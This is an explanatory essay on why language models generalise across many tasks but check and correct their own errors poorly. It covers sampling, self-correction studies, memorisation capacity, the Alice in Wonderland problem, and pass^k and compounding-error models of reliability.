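# Why language models generalise broadly but check their own errors poorly

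## How a language model writes an answer and where a check can enter

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use the same model to translate a letter, write a program and work through a physics problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that governments at the AI Safety Summit initiated, calls the models' capabilities "jagged" because leading systems may excel at some difficult tasks and fail at other, simpler ones. Models also often leave a wrong step in the output and build the rest of the answer on it.

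### From tokens to answers

A model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is a word or part of a word; a number such as 418 may be one token or three, depending on the model. Given the tokens so far, the network computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025), in *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of these predictions:

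$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. A pass is one run of the network, which takes the text so far and computes probabilities for the next token.

After each pass, a simple procedure called sampling draws one token at random according to the probabilities and appends it to the text. Suppose that after "17 × 4 =" a model gives 68 a probability of 0.9 and 78 a probability of 0.1. It will then write 78 in about one run in ten. Developers can change these odds with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which lowers the chance of 78 to about 1.2%. If 78 had started with the higher probability, the same setting would have made the mistake more likely.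 Gat and colleagues call the process irrevocable because an ordinary model cannot revise a token after drawing it, and every later prediction uses that token as input.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. This procedure does not mark sentences as true or sums as correct. In post-training, they train the network further on example answers and by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the weights shift towards the kind of answer that scored well. A score that depends only on whether the final answer is right is called an outcome reward.

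Many models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. This helps because a single pass can do only a limited amount of computation in sequence. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that demands the answer before the reasoning, which leaves an ordinary model one token in which to get the answer right. A model that has already written down 340 and 68 can read both in later passes and only has to add them.

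A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Most of today's leading systems are reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its own. The company trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without first showing it example answers. The model made 16 attempts at each question, a program checked each final answer (or ran the code the model had written against test cases), and training favoured the attempts that scored above their group's average. Apart from a reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags, only the result counted. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. The model also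 began to go back over its earlier steps, which DeepSeek had not explicitly taught it to do, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in those passages.

### What correcting an error requires

To correct an error, a system has to detect that something is wrong, locate it, and change it without breaking what was right. A system can do one of these without the others. For example, a parity bit is an extra binary digit that makes the number of ones in a message even. If a single digit flips in transmission, the count becomes odd, so the receiver can tell that the message is damaged, but not where. Codes with several parity bits, each covering a different selection of digits, can also locate the wrong digit, which the receiver can then correct by flipping it, since a binary digit has only one alternative. Locating a wrong sentence doesn't determine its correction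 in the same way, because a sentence has a great many alternatives.

Research on language models has found the same separation. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding mistakes separately from correcting them. Models at the time generally struggled to find logical mistakes, even in clear-cut cases, but their results on five reasoning tasks improved when they were told where the mistake was. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested the narrower task of identifying the first wrong step in a student's solution, and found that models had trouble even when given the correct solution.

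A checker that catches most errors can still lower a model's score when most answers are right to begin with, because rewriting the flagged answers can spoil more right ones than it fixes wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 90 answers out of 100 right, and a checker flags eight of the ten wrong answers but also one in five of the right ones, or 18. If rewriting fixes all eight wrong answers and spoils half of the 18 right ones, the score falls from 90 to 89.

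*FactCorrector* (2026) describes answering and correction as three steps. A language model produces an answer $\hat{y}$ to a question $x$, a critic produces feedback $c$ on the pair $(x,\hat{y})$, and a refiner uses $(x,\hat{y},c)$ to produce a new answer. One model can do all three. The feedback can be a full explanation or just a number, but if it is just a number, the refiner has to find the error itself.

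### Five places for a check

While a model is answering, a check can enter in any of these places:

1. within one pass through the network, before the token comes out;
2. later in the same text, when the model goes back to something it has written;
3. in a second call to the same model, with a new prompt;
4. in a different model;
5. in an outside tool, such as a calculator or a program that runs code.

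Developers can also correct a model by retraining it, which the survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) treats as a separate category. Retraining changes only the answers the model writes afterwards.

Suppose a model computes 17 × 24 by splitting 24 into 20 and 4. It writes 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 78, then 340 + 78 = 418. The right answer is 408, because 17 × 4 is 68. The error is hard to catch because it changes the result by exactly ten and the arithmetic after it is correct.

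| Test | Result for 418 |
| --- | --- |
| Redo the last line | 340 + 78 is 418, so it passes |
| Last digit | 7 × 4 is 28, so the product must end in 8, and it passes |
| Rough size | 20 × 20 is 400, which is close, so it passes |
| Divisibility by 3 | 24 is a multiple of 3 and 418 is not, so it fails, with no hint of where the fault lies |
| Redo 17 × 4 | 68, not 78, so it fails at the faulty step |

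Within one pass, the check would have to act before 78 comes out. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what information it could use. The paper traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. One pathway arrives at a rough size, "near 92", while another works out that the sum ends in 5, and together they give 95. If 17 × 4 went the same way (the study covers addition, so this is a guess), the last-digit pathway would produce an 8, which fits both 68 and 78, and the right answer would depend on the rough estimate falling between 63 and 73. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, points to a similar weakness. It found that the model Llama 3.1 8B represents a number by its remainders after division by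 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 408 and 418 the first three remainders are identical (0, 3 and 8), and only the last differs, 8 against 18. Goodfire suspects that the model's representation of this last remainder is also somewhat imprecise. Timing may be a further obstacle, since *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found that four small models check arithmetic in earlier layers than those that compute the result.

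Later in the same text, the model can read its own working. To correct the error, it would have to stop after 78 or 418, where the most likely continuation is to carry on, and write something like "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68". *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) analyses 146 episodes in which Llama 3.3 70B strayed off topic and then corrected itself. Internal features linked to backtracking stayed low during the digression, began to rise as the correction approached, and peaked just after it started. But those were lapses of topic, and a wrong product resembles a right one much more closely than a digression resembles an answer. The working is also an imperfect guide to what the network computed. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one, which was not the method they had traced.

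Even when the model notices the error, 78 stays in the text, and the model has to write a corrected line after it and use that line from then on. A few experimental systems can revise what they have already written. Gat and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to go back and redraw recent tokens, and saw relative gains of about 10% on reasoning and coding tests. *Reviser* (2026) describes models that can delete earlier tokens, and they mostly delete improbable ones. A second, older model gave the deleted tokens a median probability of 0.002, against 0.085 for those kept. Such deletion would be of little use against a 78 that had a high probability when the model wrote it. DiffusionGemma, the Google DeepMind model that Engels and colleagues studied, drafts a whole block of text at once and refines it over several steps. When it was asked how many square numbers lie between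 400 and 800, with the answer to come first, its leading candidate at the fourth step was 9. It changed this to the correct answer, 8, as the reasoning below filled in. In other cases it settled on a wrong answer early and did not correct it.

A second call to the same model starts from a new prompt. If that prompt includes the working, the model has to catch the error in the middle line even though the last line follows correctly from it. If it contains only the question, the model makes a fresh attempt, and a disagreement between 418 and 408 does not by itself show which is wrong. With more attempts, the most common answer can be chosen by vote, which lifted R1-Zero from 77.9% to 86.7% on the AIME with 16 answers. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a critical survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, distinguishes voting from self-correction because voting selects an answer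 and repairs none. Voting also helps only if the slip was an unlucky draw. With the invented odds from earlier, nine in ten fresh attempts would give 68, but a network that favoured 78 would mostly repeat it.

A different model would have to detect the same faulty line. It need not be the stronger model; Kamoi and colleagues describe several systems in which a small model, trained for the purpose, criticises the work of a large one. But it must not make the same mistake in the same place, and having separate weights does not guarantee that.

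With an outside tool, a language model no longer has to do the arithmetic. A calculator returns 408 for 17 × 24, which shows that the model's answer of 418 is wrong. Finding the faulty step requires entering the model's lines one by one, until the calculator returns 68 for 17 × 4 and the model's line doesn't match. The weak point is then the translation of the problem into a calculation. If the question was about 17 crates of 42 bottles and the model typed 24, the calculator's product will be correct for 17 × 24 but won't answer the question.

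### Two contested halves

Two things about language models need explaining. The first is how training to predict text, followed by some post-training, produces a system that can handle so many kinds of task. The second is why the same system checks its own errors poorly, when it is often able to do correctly the step it got wrong.

People dispute both that language models generalise broadly and that they check their own errors poorly. On breadth, Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations, where a volume's year can be worked out by adding to the journal's founding year. This looks like a general skill applied in unfamiliar settings. A sceptic can answer that the training text is so vast that few settings are unfamiliar. They can also point to easy cases that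 models still fail, or pass on one attempt and fail on the next.

Kamoi and colleagues found no earlier study that showed a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. They concluded that the bottleneck was getting feedback on an answer, not repairing it. But their survey covers work only up to 2024. A year later, DeepSeek reported that checking had emerged in a model trained with a reward for its final answers. Researchers still disagree about whether models can now correct themselves without outside help.

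## Why training on text produces broad generalisation

A model generalises when it succeeds on cases that differ from the ones in its training data. For example, it might correctly multiply 17 × 24 after training on text that contains many products of two-digit numbers, but not that one. A model that copes with one sort of difference may not cope with another.

| What is new | Example |
| --- | --- |
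| The example, within a familiar task | 17 × 24 |
| The combination of known skills | A question in French about 17 crates of 24 bottles, when the training text has French and has multiplication, but never together |
| The length | The product of two ten-digit numbers |
| The domain | Multiplication in an invented notation that the prompt explains |

Models often solve new examples of a familiar task but fail as the problems get longer. A high score on a school mathematics test mostly shows that a model can solve new examples, and even that is hard to establish. Researchers normally measure generalisation by keeping the test questions out of the training data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can reasonably do this with trillions of tokens. Rephrased test questions in the training data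 can also raise a model's score, and filters that search for matching phrases can miss them.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate memorising from generalising for a single piece of text. A model that gives the correct 31-digit number for 2<sup>100</sup> may have stored it or worked it out. To tell the two apart, they compare the trained model with a reference model, often a larger one with much more training text, which stands in for the general patterns of the language. If the trained model assigns a text the probability $p$ and the reference model assigns it $q$, the number of memorised bits is

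$$m=\log_2\max(p,q)-\log_2 q$$

With $q=2^{-100}$ and $p=2^{-60}$, the trained model has memorised 40 bits about that text. If $p$ is no higher than $q$, it has memorised nothing, and its success in predicting the text counts as generalisation.

### Limited room and shared procedures

A network can learn to predict the 408 that follows "17 × 24 =" in its pretraining text either by storing this product or by computing it. Each stored product takes up room, and there are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and 8.1 billion of five-digit numbers. A multiplication procedure takes a roughly fixed amount of room and improves the prediction for all of these pairs, including those whose products appear in no document.

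Morris and colleagues measured how much language models can memorise by training small ones on random sequences of tokens, which a model can only memorise because they have no pattern to learn. However much random data they supplied, the models stored no more than about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is one adjustable number in the network). At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. Developers have trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about one bit for every 520 tokens. This is an extrapolation, since the models they measured had at most 20 million parameters. The rate also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for its own family of models, which would leave even less capacity per token.

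With real text, the models memorised small datasets. As the dataset approached the model's capacity, predictions on unseen text got worse, but once it exceeded that capacity, they improved quickly. Morris and colleagues mention a theory that would explain this, in which a model without room to store each text separately has to use the same weights for several texts, and those weights usually capture a pattern the texts share. After training on the largest datasets, the models could still complete some training passages word for word, but they did so about as often for passages they had not been trained on.

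Limited room explains why a model cannot memorise everything, but not why it finds a procedure when it could simply predict badly. Part of the reason is probably that training changes the weights in many small steps, each of which improves the average prediction over a batch of texts. Training reinforces a change that helps with thousands of different sums whenever any of them comes up, but it reinforces a change that helps with a single sentence only when that sentence comes up. Mechanisms that help with many examples should therefore develop faster. This argument is informal, but it is a common explanation of why training seems biased towards simple solutions.

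A simple solution in this sense does not have to be the textbook rule. For example, one can compare two decimals by treating the digits after the point as whole numbers. This works for 3.25 and 3.41, and for any two prices in pounds and pence, but it wrongly makes 9.11 larger than 9.9.

Training a model on one kind of material can help it with another. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on sequences of balanced brackets before giving them a recall task, in which the network reads 30 pairs of symbols and has to produce the partner of one of them. This raised accuracy from 10% to 98%. Both tasks require looking back to a specific earlier place in the text, which may be why the skill carried over. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the training sequences, which kept the symbols but destroyed their order. Other artificial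 data helped with other skills. For example, the output of a simple cellular automaton helped with addition.

The effect extended to ordinary material. Jiang and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on a little artificial data, then on web text, code or mathematics. The models reached the usual quality of prediction with 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics normally needed. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) found that brief training on a memory-manipulation task improved small models' answers to questions that require combining several facts. Its explanation is that the early training changes which solutions a network later tends towards, as well as making prediction easier to learn. Both studies used artificial data that isolates one skill at a time. Ordinary text mixes such skills with facts and style, so transfer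 from it may be weaker.

### Tracing answers to documents

If models learn procedures, a document that demonstrates a procedure should influence the answers to many questions. Ruis and colleagues tested this on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a given training document had counted slightly more. For each model, they ranked 5 million documents by their influence on 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions.

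For the smaller model, the answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time, and for the larger model 30% of the time. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Yet for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers did find answers to individual steps in the sample, in documents that ranked below the top 500. A document that influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line also tended to influence the answers to the others, even when the numbers differed. Documents that showed how to calculate a slope, in formulae or in code, ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. The difference from factual questions makes sense, because a fact such as the year a library opened can't be calculated.

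The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data and could have missed rare documents containing the answers, though Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for sums with small numbers. They also chose tasks that the models got right at least 80% of the time, and a document's influence on one type of problem mostly did not carry over to other types. Their evidence therefore concerns new examples of familiar tasks.

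An influence score is an estimate, and the direct test is to remove the documents and train again. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* for 15 points of English grammar, using 67-million-parameter models. One test was whether a model prefers "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence with "herself". For each point, they set aside the sentences that their rules identified as direct examples, then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. On all 15 points, this reduced accuracy more than removing a matched random set did, by a median of about 12 percentage points.

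The influential sentences resembled the test sentences more in structure than in vocabulary. Their effect was also fairly specific, since removing the sentences chosen for a different point of grammar lowered scores by a median of only 0.3 points. The largest drops came on constructions that the models had barely learned, so they provide little evidence about well-established skills. But the experiment shows that a network can learn something about a construction from sentences that do not contain it.

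### Why having a rule does not guarantee using it

It is tempting to reason from breadth to consistency as follows:

1. The model answers correctly on cases that were not in its training data.
2. Only a general rule could produce those answers, so the network contains the rule.
3. A system that contains a rule applies it to every case the rule covers.
4. The model should therefore be right every time.

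There is good evidence that language models succeed on new cases, at least for familiar tasks. This doesn't show that the network contains the rule, because an approximate procedure can produce the same answers in most cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of addition, for instance, gives the right sum only when its rough estimate is close enough. A test made up entirely of such cases cannot distinguish the approximation from the rule.

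A network that contains the right procedure may also contain others that compete with it. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested models on riddles that depend on a trick and on plain questions that have none. Claude Opus 4.6 got 98.8% of the riddles right and 30.1% of the plain questions. It used the inventive reasoning that suits a riddle on 78% of these plain questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did worse on the riddles (81.3%) but better on the plain questions (61.6%). Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model tested that did not apply riddle reasoning to a substantial share of the plain questions. Claude Opus 4.6 is probably able to take a plain question at face value, but the familiar form of a riddle probably triggers the wrong procedure.

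A similar competition occurs in grammar. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested questions about complex sentences describing plausible or implausible events. A reader can work out who chased whom from the structure of the sentence, or guess from what dogs and cats usually do. At the sixth level of complexity, letting a Claude model reason before answering raised its accuracy on easy questions by 49 percentage points for implausible sentences but only 14 for plausible ones, as one would expect if the model had been relying on plausibility. On hard questions about plausible sentences, reasoning raised accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8%, which still left many errors.

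Wording can also affect which procedure a model uses. According to a February 2026 survey of reasoning failures, described in Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, models may answer the same question differently after a slight change of phrasing. Its co-author Peiyang Song thinks scale alone is unlikely to remove all such failures.

### The Alice in Wonderland problem

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently models solve a problem that requires one addition. Alice has $N$ brothers and $M$ sisters; how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is $M+1$, because Alice is his sister too. The researchers made four versions with different numbers, none above seven, and ran each at least 30 times per model and prompt. A model that applied the rule would do equally well on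 all four.

GPT-4 averaged 48%, but it was right almost every time on one version of the problem and almost never on another. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, also with large swings between versions, while most other models of that generation stayed well below 40%. On versions with low accuracy, the most common answer was wrong, as *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), the first version of the work, had already reported. A vote among repeated attempts would therefore not have helped.

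Control questions kept the same family but changed what the models had to find. The swings mostly disappeared when the models had to find the total number of girls, which is again $M+1$, and also when they had to find how many siblings Alice has or how many brothers her sister has. The models could therefore read the numbers, add, and count Alice as a girl. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognise the same structure in different versions of the problem. Part of the cause may be a competing shortcut of repeating the number in the question, which is correct for the brothers of Alice's sister but one too low for the sisters of her brother. This is a guess, and it would not explain why some numbers are so much harder than others.

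Later success on the problem needs careful interpretation because the problem has been public since May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, was nearly always right on the original and on a version with Bob in place of Alice, but it failed on a new version with both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original, and it too was highly accurate on most of the familiar versions but failed on the new one. They suspect that the problem had leaked into Claude's training data, which they could not inspect.

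They tested reasoning models on less exposed variants. One of these, AIW Friends, replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AIW Friends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 0.3% |

The first two columns of scores come from much harder mathematics tests and do little to predict the scores in the last column. Reasoning models did far better than ordinary ones on average, but most still varied strongly between versions of the question. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were exceptions, with averages above 70% and only weak variation, although leakage could have helped them too. Published results appear to stop with models from the first half of 2025, so it is unclear how the leading models of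 2026 would do on fresh variants. The riddle results show that at least some of them remain inconsistent on a different kind of simple question.

The set of problems is also narrow, as Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge. A 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the numbers in a wider range of school problems, and Nezhurina and colleagues read its results as showing that GPT-4o handled the changes well. Large swings in performance between equally difficult versions therefore show that a model can lack the rule for a simple problem, or fail to apply it, but not how common this is.

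### Stating a procedure and executing it

A model may correctly explain a procedure that it fails to carry out. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. The model answered that 9.11 is larger and gave the difference as 0.21. When he asked how to compare decimals in general, it correctly explained how to align the decimal points and compare digit by digit from the left. It used the same two numbers as its example and this time compared them correctly. GPT-4o also explained the method correctly but gave the wrong answer, citing software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.9.

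Zhang attributes the gap between explaining a procedure and carrying it out to next-token prediction. An explanation of long division and a worked long division are different texts, and a model can learn to continue each without connecting the two. He also argues that the architecture keeps the two abilities separate, so larger models and more data will not close the gap.

The examples support the narrower claim that being able to state a rule is poor evidence of being able to follow it. The architectural claim is harder to accept. Part of the evidence for it comes from two-dimensional maps of the network's internal representations, which Zhang concedes may miss relevant structure. Ruis and colleagues' results also count against a complete separation, because documents that merely stated the formula for a slope were among those that most influenced the models' calculations. Claude Sonnet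 4 could also execute the comparison procedure, since it got the comparison right when it worked through it as an example, but the direct question about the two numbers did not reliably trigger that procedure.

### Do models generalise worse than people?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, considers poor generalisation the fundamental weakness of current models. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He gives the example of a user who asks a model to fix a bug. The model agrees that there is a bug, but its fix introduces a second one. When the user points this out, the model agrees again and brings back the first, and the two can keep alternating. Sutskever finds this hard to reconcile with how well the same models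 do on difficult tests.

Sutskever suggested that reinforcement learning may make models too narrow, and that companies choose its tasks with benchmarks in mind. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. Patel suggested that pretraining might just be more of the first student's kind of practice, made broad by the amount of data. Sutskever replied that it is very hard to understand how a model relies on its pretraining data, but granted that more pretraining makes a model better at more or less everything.

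People need far less data than models do. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the text that a model has, and knows much less, but Sutskever thinks a teenager would not make the mistakes that models make. Evolution might explain this for vision or movement, but it can hardly have prepared people for mathematics or programming, so he infers that people have a better way of learning.

This argument combines two claims, that models need far more examples than people to learn something and that they are less dependable once they have learned it. Both could be true of a system that answers questions in more fields than any one person can. The first is compatible with the account of shared procedures above, since a model can learn a procedure from text even if it needs thousands of examples. The two bugs are only anecdotal evidence for the second, and poor generalisation may not have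 caused them. The model may have lost track of the earlier exchange, or it may agree too readily with the user.

Benchmark scores have kept rising since the interview, but unevenly. *BrainBench* (2026) is a set of simple common-sense questions. On its questions about tests carried out under the wrong conditions, GPT-4o scored zero and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93%. On questions that depend on a negation or an exception, GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode scored lowest of the models tested, at 47%, and the much older GPT-4o mini scored highest, at 73%.

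Results like these make it hard to argue that models do well only on specialist tests. But they are weak evidence of how efficiently models learn, because developers change the training data as well as the models, and a higher score may come from training on similar questions. To test Sutskever's claim, researchers would need to choose a skill that is new to both the model and the person, and count how many examples each needs to learn it.

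## Reliability over repeated attempts and long tasks

A model that can carry out a procedure but does not always use it will get the same kind of question right sometimes and wrong at other times. An average score doesn't show this inconsistency. If a model answers 95% of a company's 1,000 customer questions correctly, it may have a 5% chance of failing on each question, or it may always fail on one question in twenty and always get the rest right. The company can only find out which by asking the same questions again.

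### Success once and success every time

Let $p$ be the chance that a model answers a particular prompt correctly in one attempt. For $k$ separate attempts, researchers write the chance that at least one is right as pass@k, and the chance that all are right as pass^k:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k\qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k=p^k$$

A benchmark averages pass@k and pass^k over its prompts. Both equal ordinary accuracy for a single attempt, but with more attempts pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Pass@k is the more useful measure for a programmer who can run ten attempts against a set of tests and keep one that passes. Pass^k matters more for a system that issues refunds, where nobody picks out the good answers afterwards.

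In practice nobody knows $p$. Researchers run $n$ attempts, count the $c$ that are right, and work out what would happen if they drew $k$ of those attempts at random:

$$\text{pass@}k\approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k\approx\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If three of four attempts are right, three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain only right answers, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%. All six pairs contain at least one right answer, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%. Squaring the observed 75% would give 56% for pass^2, but estimates made that way are too high on average.

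Repetition separates the company's two possibilities:

| Model with 95% average accuracy | pass@16 | pass^16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every prompt succeeds 95% of the time | almost 100% | 44% |
| 95% of prompts always succeed, 5% never do | 95% | 95% |

These are the two extremes, so a model that averages 95% can have a pass^16 anywhere from 44% to 95%, depending on how its errors are spread over the prompts.

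Further attempts help when the errors are scattered over all prompts. The majority answer of three attempts would be right 99.3% of the time, and someone who could recognise a right answer on sight would find one among 16 attempts almost every time. When the same 5% of prompts always fail, the majority answer to those prompts is still wrong, and the model needs further training, a tool or help from a different system. These fixed failures are easier to manage, though, because a company can find them by testing each prompt once and send those prompts to a person. It can't do this with scattered errors, since a prompt that passed the test may fail later. GPT-4's swings in accuracy between versions of the Alice problem were close to the pattern of fixed failures.

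### An exam made of easy questions

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), which measures this kind of consistency on very easy questions. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related prompts. One task is to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers started from failures that people had shared on social media, identified the single skill each one involved, and wrote new prompts to test those skills. Each prompt had to be easy for a person without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd.

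The main measure, family pass^4, requires a model to answer all four variants of a prompt in a family correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 right answers. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and succeeded at least once in every family. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

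If a model had the same 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. The leaders did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families. On these round figures, the average family has about half a wrong answer. Since only about 14% of families fail, a failing family averages three or four wrong answers out of 16. The model may get one variant wrong nearly every time, or it may slip occasionally on all four. Even a family with some right answers can include a variant that the model always gets wrong.

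Vision questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning before the answer helped much less on these questions than on those about text and symbols. That makes sense if the errors come from misreading the picture. A longer chain of thought gives a model more chances to redo a count or a sum, but it may not help much if the model has already misread the colour of a letter.

The error rates do not carry over to easy questions in general, because the researchers kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five models, tested in May and June 2026, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Google DeepMind also develops the Gemini models, which took the test alongside models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has released only about a fifth of the prompts for others to inspect. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models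 made significant progress on the test in the six months before its release. But even a model that passes 92% of the families can still fail an elementary question that it answered correctly on another attempt.

### The compounding-error argument

A long answer is itself a series of attempts, because the model has to get one step after another right. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a long-standing critic of language models, is associated with a pessimistic argument about this. If each step has a chance $e$ of going wrong, an answer of $n$ steps is right with probability

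$$(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, an answer of 100 steps is right 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 steps is almost never right. On this view, no realistic improvement would make a model dependable over a long task, because any error rate above zero makes failure almost certain if the task is long enough.

The same formula also supports a more hopeful conclusion. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the length of task that a model completes with a given success rate $s$, if its accuracy per step is $p=1-e$:

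$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step can complete a 69-step task half the time. With 99.9% accuracy, it can complete a 693-step task half the time. The second model can do tasks ten times as long, but on a test of single steps it would score less than one percentage point higher, which might look like the end of progress. Each further doubling of task length requires a smaller gain in accuracy per step.

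Both conclusions depend on the formula. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, start from a version that needs no assumptions, in which each step has its own probability given everything before it. If $e_i$ is the chance of an error at step $i$ when all the earlier steps were right, then

$$P(\text{no errors})=(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n)$$

Deriving $(1-e)^n$ from this as the probability of making no errors requires assuming that the error rate is the same at every step and in every task. Treating it as the probability of a right answer also requires assuming that the model never recovers from an error.

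The assumption of a common error rate fails when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the error rate is 0.1% per step in half of all tasks and 1.9% in the other half. The average is still 1%, but 53% of tasks finish 100 steps without an error, rather than the 37% expected under a common rate. The errors are concentrated in the harder tasks, much as the leading models' errors are concentrated in a few families of easy questions. Someone who knows only the average error rate will therefore underestimate how often long tasks are completed without an error.

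The definition of a step also matters. If every token is a step, the formula is hard to reconcile with the performance of reasoning models. R1-Zero wrote thousands of tokens for each problem and got 77.9% of the AIME problems right. For an answer of 5,000 tokens, the formula would imply an error rate of about one token in 20,000. It's more likely that most tokens carry almost no risk and that the model repairs some of its errors, although such a low rate is possible.

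### Adding recovery

Suppose that a model on the right track goes wrong at each step with probability $e$, and a model that has gone wrong finds and repairs the error at each step with probability $r$. The chance $a_t$ of being on track after step $t$ then follows

$$a_{t+1}=(1-e)\,a_t+r\,(1-a_t)$$

The model stays on track if it was on track and made no error, or returns if it was off track and recovered. After enough steps, departures and returns balance, so that $e\,a=r\,(1-a)$. The long-run share of steps on track is therefore

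$$a=\frac{r}{e+r}$$

If the model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step and a 20% chance of recovering at each step after one, it runs for an average of 100 steps before an error and then takes an average of five to recover. It is therefore on track for about 95% of steps (100 of every 105). If the recovery rate is zero, the formula reduces to LeCun's.

| Recovery rate per step (error rate 1%) | On track after 100 steps | On track after 1,000 steps |
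| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% |
| 20% | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 98% | 98% |

In this model, even a modest recovery rate eventually stops the decline. After that, the length of the task no longer matters, only the ratio of the error rate to the recovery rate. Halving the error rate has the same long-run effect as doubling the recovery rate, so a developer can improve a language model's long answers by making it better at catching errors, even if it makes just as many.

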